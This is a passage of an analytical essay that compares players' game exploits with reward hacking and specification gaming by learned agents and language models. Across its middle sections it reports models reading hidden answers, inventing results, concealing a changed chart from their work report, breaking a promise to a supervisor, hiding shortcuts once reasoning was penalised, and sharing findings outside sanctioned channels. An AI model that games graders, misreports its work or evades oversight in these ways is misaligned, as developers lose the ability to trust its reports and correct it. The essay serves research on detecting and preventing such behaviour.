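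Thaman had the most success with patches to the environment, which included removing the grader's files from the agent's reach, randomising file names and checking each step more strictly. Together, the patches reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent and hardly changed the success rate. The best single patch cut exploits by only about 40 percent, so different exploits needed different patches.

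This doesn't test whether new exploits follow patches, because none of the models trained in the patched environment. OpenAI's seekers had hundreds of millions of games to find another way into a shelter, but Thaman's models first encountered the new defences during the test. Thaman expects later models to find subtler ways round them.

### Whether agents know that an exploit is unintended

In many cases, the models' reasoning suggests that they know they are cheating or exploiting a bug. Roth and colleagues quote o3 as writing that it "can cheat" in the Tower of Hanoi by ignoring the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified a bug as a bug and said it would exploit it. In one Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the short-guess trick because it broke the rules, then looked for where the game stored the secret word.

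That last distinction is odd, but the instructions partly explain it. The agent's task was to guess five-letter words, and nothing in the instructions forbade reading other files. Roth and colleagues left this unclear on purpose, because real instructions rarely cover everything. A model may also open a file just out of curiosity. Deliberately breaking a stated rule is better evidence that a model knows what the designer wanted.

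In Thaman's study, models gave an explicit reason for 72 percent of the exploits where their reasoning was visible. They usually presented the exploit as a sensible way to save time, not as cheating. One model invented its results and described this as producing a valid submission under time pressure.

The essay *why do models task game* describes how DeepSeek v4 Pro changed its approach during a task. The model had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. If it failed, it was supposed to undo its changes and leave the work marked as a draft. It noticed that the automatic checks would not catch a change in the chart's appearance. At first it still decided to preserve the appearance, and it twice undid changes that altered it.

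After more than a hundred steps, it gave up on this and submitted a version that was fast enough but looked different. It reasoned that the change "might be considered a feature, not a bug", and didn't mention the difference in its description of the work. This happened in only two of 77 runs, so the case shows that a model can recognise the intention and override it, but not that this is common.

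The essay also reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's behaviour depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and the credit for partial success. A fixed habit of taking shortcuts wouldn't vary with these beliefs. In other cases, though, the model seemed to convince itself that it had succeeded, using rough calculations that favoured that conclusion, and its reasoning contained no plan to deceive anyone.

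Players have made similar excuses, as when Quake speedrunners jokingly called zigzagging a feature. But players argued publicly over tricks such as wavedashing and skiing, and these arguments could lead to a shared rule, like a speedrunning category without glitches. Players who disliked the result could refuse to use the trick.

A language model usually decides alone, in the middle of a task, whether an exploit is acceptable, and its decision doesn't bind the next run. It also has an interest in the answer, since the exploit would let it finish. The players' position was often more defensible. The rules of Tribes didn't forbid jumping on a hill, and Dynamix came to approve of skiing, whereas few designers would come to approve of an agent that reads the answers or invents its results.

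### Google's penalty on written reasoning

If models discuss their exploits before using them, developers can look for cheating in the written reasoning. They may then want to penalise the model during training whenever such thoughts appear. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes what happened in a small training run that put this kind of pressure on the model's reasoning. The run wasn't part of the training of any model that Google released.

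According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61 percent during training. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 11 were silent and 89 discussed. If the total rose by 26 percent, the model would take 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 discussed. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while discussed ones would have fallen by only about 10 percent. The much larger fall in hacking-related terms suggests that the model also became less explicit about the shortcuts it still mentioned. This calculation is rough because the 26 percent rise was in solution features that tend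 to accompany shortcuts, not in a count of the shortcuts themselves.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning during training. The model discussed shortcuts at about the same rate throughout that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing them in the other run. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of shortcuts in the comparison run, so the penalty may have had nothing to do with the 26 percent rise.

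## What made the exploits spread

Skiing became the dominant way to move in Tribes, but the few players who encountered the Q\*bert scoring bug did not benefit from it for decades. Both were accidents in the code that gave a large advantage to anyone who could use them, so the size of the advantage can't fully explain why exploits spread.

The table compares nine exploits by seven features that could have affected their spread. Some entries are judgements, especially those on partial attempts and closeness to ordinary play.

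| Exploit | Advantage | Does a partial attempt pay? | Repeatable? | Close to ordinary play? | Competition | Easy to copy? | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | Very large | Yes | On almost any slope | Yes | Team matches | Yes, especially with scripts | No, later official |
| Strafe jumping | Up to double speed | Yes | Wherever there is room | Yes | Matches and races | The basics | No, after a failed attempt |
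| Wavedashing | Moderate, varies by character | Rarely | Yes | Fairly | Tournaments | With practice | Only from the sequel |
| Neo-slide | Small, on some corners | No, it costs time | Yes | Fairly | Records | Yes, once explained | No |
| A01 road seam | About 0.08 seconds | No | Only with exact inputs | Fairly | Records | By replaying the inputs | Not as far as is known |
| Box surfing | Large once ramps are locked | Only the first steps | With a ramp and a box | Partly | Two learning teams | By copying the network | No, but hiders countered it |
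| Q\*bert scoring bug | Hundreds of thousands of points | No | About one game in four | Partly | None | With exact timing | No |
| Leaving the StarCraft II battlefield | Large for a beginner | No, but walking is enough | Yes | Yes | Scripted opponent | By copying the network | Yes |
| Short guesses in Wordle | Most of the answer | Yes | Every game | Yes | None | Yes | No, planted on purpose |

Skiing, strafe jumping and wavedashing are all repeatable, consist of ordinary actions and help against human opponents. But they are in the table because they became famous, and nobody has kept a comparable list of tricks that players found and dropped. We therefore can't tell from the table alone which features made them spread. We can still work out why most of the features should matter and whether the same reasons apply to a learned agent.

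### Whether half a trick is worth anything

Suppose a trick takes ten steps, and at each step a beginner chooses at random between a right and a wrong action. If the choices are independent, the beginner gets all ten right once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tries on average. If completing only some of the steps brings no reward, a beginner needs about 710 tries for an even chance of seeing the trick work at least once.

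Now suppose each right choice earns its own reward, and the beginner can tell which choice earned it. The beginner can then keep each right choice as it turns up, and will have found them all after about five tries on average. With twenty steps, getting the whole trick right by chance in a single try would take more than a million tries on average, while learning it one step at a time would still take only about six.

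Some real tricks are much closer to the second case, although they aren't literally rows of coin flips. One well-timed hop in Tribes already preserves some speed. In Quake III, a player who jumps and holds two keys goes faster without steering. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, describes its self-play similarly in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. He says the program keeps whatever works against its current self, and millions of these "micro discoveries" add up to ideas that nobody had before.

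A trick is hardest to learn when a failed attempt is worse than not trying. Suppose a ten-step slide saves two seconds when it works and loses one when it doesn't. It then has to work more than a third of the time to be worth trying, so the driver has to get each step right about 90 percent of the time. A driver who gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes 11 percent of the slides and loses about 0.7 seconds per attempt on average. An agent at that stage, guided by reward alone, would learn to stop sliding, which is roughly what happened with Yosh's agent and the neo-slide.

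Human players get through this stage because they have learned from other people that the trick will eventually help them. A learned agent usually needs someone to supply a substitute for that knowledge, such as Yosh's temporary bonus or a starting position near the point where the trick becomes useful.

Language-model agents run into the same problem on long tasks. *TrajEvolve* (2026) says early learning is slow because the untrained model seldom completes a complex task and so gets little feedback. The paper's method removes redundant steps from the model's own attempts, which gives the model better examples than it would often produce by itself. Early learning was noticeably faster with this method.

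### How often an agent tries it

An agent can't earn reward for something it never does. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, an essay on language-model training, argues more generally that exploration determines which behaviour the reward function evaluates. Exploits close to ordinary play are therefore easier to discover. Everyone who plays Tribes jumps on hills, and everyone who plays Melee sometimes dodges near the ground, but hardly anyone keeps moving the joystick in Q\*bert after finishing a level.

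For agents, a head start can matter more than a small difference in reward. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, explores this in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which simulates an agent that chooses among three actions. Each update to an action's score is proportional both to how much better the action is than the agent's current average and to how likely the agent already is to choose it. If two actions earn equal reward, the one that starts out more likely keeps increasing its lead.

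Geodesic then uses one action to represent doing a task honestly and another to represent cheating. The honest method works on 80 percent of tasks, and the cheat always works. When the two actions start out equally likely, the agent learns to cheat. When the cheat starts out rare enough, the agent learns the honest method first, then switches to cheating with enough further training.

Chance also plays a part. In versions where the agent learned from small samples, it sometimes cheated early by chance and then kept cheating, even from starting points that looked safe on average. Similarly, in the Q\*bert experiment, only one of three training runs with the main settings found the scoring bug. Geodesic stresses that the models are meant to build intuition and don't prove that language models behave this way.

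### What it earns, and how reliably

A larger advantage helps both players and agents because it is easier to notice. Suppose scores in a game typically vary by 100 points from one match to the next, and a trick adds 10. Someone would have to compare about 800 matches with the trick and 800 without it to see a difference of twice the statistical error. If the trick added 50 points, 32 of each would be enough.

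Most Melee players saw little use in wavedashing until Ken showed them what it could do. This may be partly because its benefit was hard to see right away. In a deterministic racing game, players can immediately see a gain of a hundredth of a second.

Players also care how enjoyable a trick is to use. During testing of Tribes 3: Rivals, the developers made it much easier to hit a flying opponent directly with the disc launcher. Mick Larkins told Lane that this was fun for about five minutes. Players seem to have valued the shot partly because it was hard. A learned agent, by contrast, will use a trick more if it becomes easier.

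Repeatability matters less when a failed attempt does little harm. The successful Q\*bert agent usually failed to set off the bug, but it lost little because it went on playing an ordinary game. A player such as FujiSkunk, who couldn't set off the bug at will and hadn't noticed the points, had no reason to practise it. Failure did more harm at the A01 seam, where a missed attempt could spoil the whole run.

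### Opponents

Competition pushes players to adopt a trick they might otherwise ignore. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin write that nearly everyone who hopes to be competitive at Quake III has to learn at least the basics of strafe jumping. Players who dislike hopping down corridors can refuse, but they will lose to those who use the trick.

Agents in self-play face the same pressure, because an exploit's value depends on what their opponents have learned. Box surfing was almost useless until the hiders locked the ramps away, and it lost most of its value once they locked the boxes too. An exploit that opponents can counter may therefore never take over completely. For example, if its advantage were 1 − 2p, where p is the share of opponents' games in which they face it, it would stop spreading when p reached one half.

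An agent that trains alone faces a rising standard even without an opponent to counter its tricks. Many training methods score each action against the agent's own recent average. As the agent improves, behaviour that used to count as good falls below that average and becomes rarer. Yosh's agent gave up sliding where it didn't help, even though it drove alone.

### Copying

Players mostly learn exploits from one another. Somebody who has seen skiing knows that it is possible, which removes the hardest part of the search. They then only have to practise. Quake players have made detailed videos on how to reach the railgun with a strafe jump, and a film of group stunts in DeFrag had more than 380,000 views when Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin wrote about it. In Tribes, players could download a script that automated most of the skill.

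The glitch behind strafe jumping also spread through reused code. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin found the same acceleration function in Quake II, and a nearly identical one in Return to Castle Wolfenstein, which another studio built on the Quake III engine. A player who had learned the trick in one of these games could use much of it in another. Trained agents are usually worse at transferring what they have learned. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents benefited only modestly from their experience on new tasks in the same kind of arena.

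Within a single game, however, agents can copy much more completely than people can. A research team usually runs one network in many instances of the game at once, so a discovery in one can change the agent's behaviour in all of them after the next update. DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents were separate networks, but training repeatedly replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones. A copied network has already learned the timing, so it needs no practice.

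People and agents also copy each other. The Melee agents MIMIC and Faynt learned from recordings of human games. Silver recounts that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study.

Language models can pass on a trick by writing notes to themselves or to each other. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had shared findings on an unsanctioned message board.

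### Two simple models of spread

Two equations illustrate the difference between copying a trick and learning it by trial and error. Nobody has fitted either equation to data from these games.

In the first, p is the share of players who use an exploit and D is its advantage. Players meet at random, and those who don't use the exploit copy it from those who do, at a rate that depends on how well it works. New users appear only when a non-user meets a user, so

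dp/dt = D p(1 − p).

In the second, p is the probability that a single agent uses the exploit. The agent has one adjustable number, θ, called a logit, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its average reward is Dp plus a constant. Plain policy-gradient training changes θ in proportion to how much the average reward would rise, which is D p(1 − p). But a small change in θ changes p by only p(1 − p) times as much, so the same factor comes in twice:

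dp/dt = D p²(1 − p)².

When p is small, growth is proportional to p in the first equation and to p² in the second. A rare exploit spreads slowly under plain policy-gradient training, both because the agent seldom tries it and because each adjustment barely changes how likely the agent is to try it again.

With D = 1 and a learning rate of 1, the time needed to reach one half is as follows.

| Starting probability or share | Copying | Plain policy gradient |
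|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 108 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,013 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 10,017 |

Making an exploit ten times rarer at the start adds only 2.3 time units to the time it takes to spread in the copying model, but multiplies that time by roughly ten under the plain policy gradient. Doubling the exploit's advantage halves the time in both models. So for an agent trained with the plain policy gradient, an exploit that starts out ten times more common can spread sooner than one with five times the advantage.

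Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because their time units differ. A time unit in the first model stands for some amount of contact between people, perhaps weeks of it, while a computer can make thousands of policy updates in a day. The table therefore doesn't mean that agents learn about 150 times more slowly than players.

Neither model can explain how an exploit is first discovered. The copying model starts with users already present, and in the second model an agent with p = 0 would stay there forever. The copying model also assumes that everyone can learn the trick at once and that nobody refuses to use it, although some Melee players refused to wavedash. The second model treats the exploit as one yes-or-no choice with no intermediate steps, and it assumes that the agent knows the average effect of its actions exactly.

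That last assumption is generous. If an agent uses an exploit once in 1,000 attempts and learns from 16 attempts at a time, about 98 percent of its updates contain no example of the exploit. This may help explain why OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents needed large batches.

### Training methods that spread rare behaviour faster

The slow second curve depends on the training method. A natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much the agent's behaviour changes, not by how much θ changes. Here it divides the update to θ by p(1 − p), which cancels one of the two factors of p(1 − p) and gives dp/dt = D p(1 − p), as in the copying model.

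GRPO, a common method for training language models, falls between the two. It compares the scores of a group of attempts at the same task and divides them by how widely they vary. If the groups are very large and only the exploit makes scores vary, an exploit that starts in 1 in 1,000 attempts takes about 63 time units to reach half of them. With small groups, the agent still has to try the exploit by chance.

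Real networks also learn about several behaviours at once. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for language models in which the probability of one sequence of actions also depends on the rewards of other sequences, weighted by how strongly learning about one affects the other. A rare exploit that shares most of its steps with successful ordinary play could therefore become more likely before the agent ever completes it. The seekers in hide-and-seek learned to climb ramps before they first surfed.

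There is some evidence that the simpler, faster equation describes language models fairly well. It is a special case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the average level of a trait changes with the trait's covariance with success. For a yes-or-no behaviour with advantage D, that covariance is exactly D p(1 − p). *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derived a version of the Price equation for reinforcement learning, and its estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO.

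Soubki and colleagues were mainly interested in traits that the reward doesn't target. Such a trait can still spread if it happens to occur in successful attempts, an effect they call hitchhiking. Players probably pick up some habits the same way, since someone who copies a record run may copy its pointless movements along with the useful ones.

### Removing an exploit that has spread

Researchers removed exploits more readily than game studios did, partly because nobody else depended on the exploits. The StarCraft II team could change the battlefield's boundary without upsetting a community of players, but people had spent years practising strafe jumping by the time Carmack tried to stop it.

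Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin add a technical reason. Changing a movement becomes riskier as developers build more code and maps around it, even if the faulty lines are easy to find. The Wolfenstein programmers usually signed their changes to id's engine code, apparently as a precaution.

A patch to the environment can make an exploit impossible at once, but a patch to the reward takes effect only as the agent learns. Suppose designers subtract a penalty c each time the agent uses an exploit with advantage D. If c is smaller than D, the exploit is still worth using. If c is larger, the exploit declines, perhaps slowly. An agent that uses it 99.9 percent of the time rarely tries anything else, so it has few chances to learn that another action is now better. With a net disadvantage of 1, the plain policy-gradient model takes another 1,013 time units to reduce the exploit's use from 99.9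 percent to 50 percent.

Changing the reward for one behaviour can also affect others. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to predict what happens when developers edit the reward partway through training, then train for a few hundred more steps. In its main expected example, a higher reward for formatting, such as bullet points, may also favour longer answers, because they tend to contain more formatting. Penalising an exploit could likewise suppress useful behaviour that tends to occur with it.

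### Habits that work in many environments

The two models cover a single exploit in a single game, but more general habits can spread too. One, which researchers call reward-seeking, is to work out what the grader (the program that scores an agent's output) will reward and do that, even if the user or developer wants something else. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders mostly reward what the developers want, so a reward-seeking agent and a well-intentioned one usually behave alike.

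Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

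The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

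The model probably did not just become more responsive to whatever the documents told it. Højmark and colleagues also gave it harmless preferences about coding style, such as whether to use double quotes, and measured whose preference it followed in 14 sets of coding tasks. It increasingly followed the grader's preference, but its choices between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed comparatively little.

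After training in how to cheat on tests, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Practice with one kind of exploit seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

It isn't clear how common this effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so the result doesn't overturn the finding for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

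The variety of the training may partly explain such differences. *Physics of RL*, an informal post, uses a toy model to develop the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test hypotheses like this one.

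The plain policy-gradient model roughly suggests why variety might have this effect. Suppose developers divide a fixed amount of training equally among 100 environments. An exploit that works in only one of them gets a hundredth of the training, so it takes about 101,000 time units to go from 1 in 1,000 to one half. A habit that works equally well in all 100 and carries over fully between them still takes only 1,013. By the same reasoning, training on many Trackmania tracks should favour speedslides, which work on any fast track, over the seam on A01.

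Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly suggests that widely applicable patterns of thought may have an advantage because training reinforces them in more situations. But that advantage depends on how well they transfer between environments. In the more detailed model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely if it gives the agent an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as skills specific to each environment. Under these conditions, even a habit that starts out very rare can become dominant if the training is varied enough.

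The post describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not improve the agent's performance when it thinks about the grader. One commenter also objected that the model leaves out the effort of learning. If reward-seeking only helps an agent that already has the skills for each environment, the agent may do better to keep improving those skills. The post proposes testing the idea on small language models, in which researchers could set the advantage of reward-seeking and measure how far it carries over.

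## How well the player record predicts learned agents

A developer could use a glitch that players exploit to predict four things about a learned agent: it will find exploits, it will find this one, the exploit will dominate its behaviour, and a patch will lead to another exploit. There is good evidence for the first prediction. The other three hold only under conditions that the developer has to check.

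### Whether agents will find exploits

Almost every agent described so far found an exploit, but many became known for that reason. Researchers seldom write up an agent that simply learned what they wanted. Dharna and colleagues consider inventive and sometimes mischievous behaviour normal for AI agents, but they picked their 26 anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often surprises happen.

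By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming, but estimating how often it happens would also require the number of training projects the examples came from. The rate would be 6 percent of projects if there were 1,000 and 0.06 percent if there were 100,000. Lists of famous glitches have the same problem, since nobody counts the hours that players spent jumping at walls without finding a glitch.

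Automated game testing fills part of this gap, because researchers often know about some of the bugs in advance and can count how many an agent finds. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues at the game company Electronic Arts built a map 500 metres square with climbable walls and elevators, and planted bugs in it. They then trained 320 copies of an agent that earned reward only for visiting places. The reward for the Nth visit to a place was 0.5 × (1 − N/500), so it gradually fell to zero as visits accumulated.

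The agents found every planted spot where a character would get stuck, plus an unplanned one. They also found a corner where the slope let them climb a wall instead of taking the elevator. In an early version of the map, they got wedged between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky. Getting stuck isn't an exploit, though, and an agent that goes everywhere will eventually reach every spot where it can get stuck.

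Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, set a task closer to a player's. Their agents had to reach four places that were hard to get to, and had six recordings of the intended route to each. The reward was

R = αc + (1 − α)i + g,

where c pays for novelty, i for resembling the recordings and g for reaching the goal. The program picked a new α between 0 and 1 for each attempt, so the same agent sometimes copied people and sometimes wandered off.

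| Reward | Bugs found | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty and imitation, varying mix | 13 | 1.91 million |
| Novelty alone | 10 | 2.39 million |
| Novelty and imitation, equal mix | 7 | 1.14 million |
| Imitation alone | 1 | 0.84 million |

One of the bugs allowed unlimited jumps in mid-air, and an agent learned to use it deliberately to get over a wall. None of the other testers did anything as similar to skiing. But Sestini and colleagues don't say how many bugs the map contained, so we can't calculate a hit rate from the 13.

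For hit rates, we need studies that give the total. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, used bugs that developers had already reported in two commercial online role-playing games. They compared three professional human testers, their own language-model agent TITAN, and a version of the reinforcement-learning tester that Zheng, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Wuji* (2019). The original Wuji had found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games. (The much larger figure of 1,349 bugs in *Wuji* refers to bugs that the researchers analysed beforehand.)

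Three other studies give rates for different kinds of tester. *Enhancing the Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for Video Game Testing* (2020) used small grid games to test programs that plan by simulating possible moves. *GBQA* tested language models on games with injected bugs. For *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), Maniar and Banatt at Riot Games planted 48 defects in a role-playing game that was unpublished, so the models couldn't have read a walkthrough.

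| Study | Tester | Known bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, first game | Reinforcement-learning agent | 5 of 11 |
| Wang and colleagues, first game | Human professionals | 2 of 11 |
| Wang and colleagues, first game | TITAN | 9 of 11 |
| *Enhancing the Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for Video Game Testing*, one game | Baseline search program | At most 44% |
| *Enhancing the Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for Video Game Testing*, one game | Human testers combined | 90% |
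| *GBQA* | Best language model | 48% |
| Maniar and Banatt | Two best language models | 31 of 48 each |

The first three rows use a total of 11 bugs, inferred from the percentages that Wang and colleagues report, although their text mentions nine. The table above omits the second game because their totals for it conflict, with the reinforcement-learning agent finding four bugs in one of their tables and two in another.

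Only one row is about reinforcement learning, and it covers 11 bugs in one game. The agent also earned reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which an agent trained only to win wouldn't. But it had at most an hour per task, while OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents played hundreds of millions of games, so the true rate for an ordinary agent could be higher or lower.

The language-model results are even further from a test of physics exploits. Maniar and Banatt's agents reported bugs rather than using them, and none of the seven categories of planted bug covered movement physics. The agents moved with commands such as "go to this place", so they couldn't have tapped a jump key while going downhill. But they did find problems that nobody had planted, and the best model found 11 of these.

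When training is long and several flaws raise the reward, a developer should expect an exploit of some kind, even if the agent has only a modest chance of finding each flaw. Suppose that chance is 45 percent, independently of the others. If a game has five useful flaws, the agent will find at least one 95 percent of the time, but all five only 2 percent of the time.

### Whether they will be the players' exploits

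It is much harder to predict from the same figures which exploit an agent will find. Some agents discovered players' tricks, such as knee-scraping in QWOP, without help, while others needed a bonus or an expert's recordings.

The study by Wang and colleagues allows a rough check of whether people and agents find the same bugs. In the first game, at least one kind of tester found a bug in seven of the ten tasks. The reinforcement-learning agent found bugs in five of those seven, and the human testers found bugs in two, both of which were among the agent's five. Chance alone would produce this overlap about half the time.

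People and agents also searched differently. The human testers completed every task in that game but reached only 27 percent of the states the researchers counted, while the reinforcement-learning agent completed 74 percent of its attempts and reached 63 percent of the states. However, the agent never discovered that handing over one item with an on-screen button could freeze the game, because it always used the inventory menu instead.

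Agents are better at finding the bugs people find when they pursue the same aims. In *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (2019), Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer collected 427 runs by human testers and wrote a program to infer the testers' aims. One such aim might be to check whether a character can walk through a wall. Agents then pursued the same aims in three grid games containing 45 bugs, and their results were competitive with the human testers'.

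Human-like agents also did well in the grid game from *Enhancing the Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for Video Game Testing*, where all but one version found every bug. The baseline programs' best score fell from 44 to 40 percent when they had more computing time, so a lack of time doesn't explain their low scores.

Recordings of ordinary play are less useful for finding new bugs. The imitation-only agent in the study by Sestini and colleagues found only one bug, probably because its recordings showed the intended routes. An agent can learn a trick directly if the recordings already contain it, as ranked Melee games contain wavedashing.

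OpenAI's Minecraft agents, which Dharna and colleagues describe, show how much an agent's starting point matters. The agents first learned from videos of people playing, then trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for obtaining certain items. A player can make an item appear without crafting it by clicking it in the recipe book and quickly closing the inventory. The item is unusable, but the reward code counted it.

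An agent first trained on a broad collection of videos learned this glitch and then couldn't make a pickaxe, because it had no working crafting table. An agent trained only on the first few minutes of games, when people reliably make basic tools, didn't learn the glitch. The researchers think it had a stronger habit of crafting items properly.

A known player exploit is therefore good evidence that a usable flaw exists, but only weak evidence that a particular agent will find it. The agent is much more likely to find the exploit if it has the necessary controls and even a clumsy attempt earns reward, or if it learns from people who already use the trick.

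### Whether an exploit will take over

Once an agent finds an exploit that reliably raises its reward, it usually keeps using it. The CoastRunners boat kept circling its lagoon, and the StarCraft agents kept leaving the battlefield. An exploit may not become an agent's main strategy if it often fails or if opponents learn to counter it, as the hiders did with box surfing.

Its popularity among players adds little to this prediction, because players also take up or avoid tricks for reasons that agents don't share.

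An agent can also get stuck on something that players would ignore. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that a programmer named Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red by rewarding it for seeing new screens. It left the starting room, went outdoors and stayed near animated water and flowers, because the slight changes in the picture kept counting as new screens. Whidden couldn't have predicted this from a list of popular player exploits, but might have by looking closely at the reward.

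Expert players can also show how much a trick is worth to someone who has mastered it. If the best players finish a course in 60 seconds without the trick and 57 with it, an agent rewarded for finishing quickly can use it to cut its time by about 5 percent. The developer still has to check how much of that gain the reward reflects, especially if the agent looks only a few seconds ahead.

### What happens after a patch

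Hide-and-seek is the best example of new exploits appearing after a patch. After the researchers stopped the hiders from running away, the agents learned to surf on boxes and force ramps through walls. The StarCraft example is less certain. Dharna and colleagues write that agents began leaving the battlefield after the researchers patched the shield exploit, but Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, says they did this in "the first experiments".

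Some patches worked. After Gordillo and colleagues changed the slope at the climbable corner, the elevator was the only way up. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the Pokémon agent began to explore the rest of the map. These accounts may stop too early to include later exploits, but neither is evidence that a new exploit always follows a patch.

A new exploit might also have appeared without the patch. If agents discover one every 100 million games on average, whether or not the game is patched, the chance of at least one new exploit in the 200 million games after a patch is 86 percent. To measure the effect of a patch, researchers would need to train two copies of the same agent, patch the game for only one, and count the new exploits in both. None of these accounts includes such a comparison.

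It is still plausible that patches encourage new exploits, because an agent that loses a trick that earned it reward has more to gain from finding another, provided there is another flaw it can find. The player record offers little evidence on this. Dynamix kept skiing, id gave up on removing strafe jumping, and players who missed wavedashing in Brawl could go back to Melee, whereas an agent can't refuse an update. Developers should check an agent again after each patch, but they have little basis for predicting that it will find a new exploit.

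### Whether the players were gaming the specification

To count as specification gaming, a trick has to meet the stated objective while going against what the designers intended. Nearly all the player cases have a clear objective, so whether a trick counts depends on what the designers intended and when they intended it.

| Case | Objective | Intention | Specification gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing when Tribes came out | Capture flags | Disputed, but Youngblood says he had approved it | Probably not |
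| Strafe jumping in 1999 | Win the match | Carmack wanted players to run | Yes, by his standard |
| Strafe jumping in Quake Live | Win the match | Official tutorials taught it | No |
| Wavedashing in Melee | Knock opponents out | The developers knew about it and left it in | Probably not |
| Glitches in a speedrun category that allows them | Finish fastest | The community that sets the rules permits them | No |

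On one reading, players who used these tricks acted as learned agents do, pursuing the game's goal in a way that disrupted the designers' plan. Carmack's complaints about strafe jumping are the best evidence for this reading.

On the other reading, a designer who accepts an exploit makes it part of the game. However skiing began, Tribes 2 has a training mission for it, so it would be strange to accuse a player who skis there of defeating the designers' intention.

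The two readings conflict only if we ignore when the designers accepted the trick. Accepting it changes the specification only from then on. If beta players discovered skiing and Dynamix approved it later, players who skied before the approval were still gaming the specification.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that whether exploiting a loophole counts as a success also depends on a person's purpose. Someone testing a learning algorithm can treat it as a success because it shows the algorithm pursues its objective well, while someone who wants the Lego bricks stacked will see the same behaviour as a failure. Game designers can have both reactions, as people at id did to strafe jumping.

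Whether a designer has come to like a trick doesn't help predict an agent's behaviour, because the same code and reward will produce the same training either way. It does matter when we choose examples. Strafe jumping in 1999 is a fair comparison for an agent that does something its developers don't want, while skiing is better evidence of how a useful trick can reshape a game.

### Rules that nobody put in the code

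Dharna and colleagues suggest a reason why people may be a poor guide to agents, which have to follow only the constraints in the code. They write that human players may also respect constraints that designers left unstated, through common sense, physical intuition or familiarity with the task.

This is too strong as a general description of players. Players wouldn't expect from physical intuition that a soldier in heavy armour should hop down a hill, or that a fighter should get around by dodging into the floor, but many did these things once they knew that they helped. Speedrunners look for glitches, and studios pay testers to do the same.

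People do often stay on the expected route when they have no particular reason to leave it. The human testers in the study by Wang and colleagues knew they were testing a game, yet saw only about a quarter of its states. TITAN found a place that none of the human testers came across, where a missing file let the character pass through walls and floors into empty space.

People can also agree to follow a rule that the game's code doesn't enforce. Speedrunners compete in no-glitches categories, and some Melee players refused to wavedash. But people don't always add such constraints, and the existence of a no-glitches category suggests that many runners would use glitches if the rules allowed them.

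Learned agents don't always exploit a flaw that would earn them reward. The Minecraft agent that had learned from the opening minutes of games crafted items properly, even though the code would have rewarded it for using the glitch. It probably avoided the glitch out of habit rather than because it was following a rule. Language models can also follow instructions that the environment doesn't enforce, although such instructions don't stop all cheating.

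The tricks that players ban therefore deserve as much of a developer's attention as the ones they use. A community may have banned a trick because it is so effective, and an agent trained from scratch has no information about the ban.

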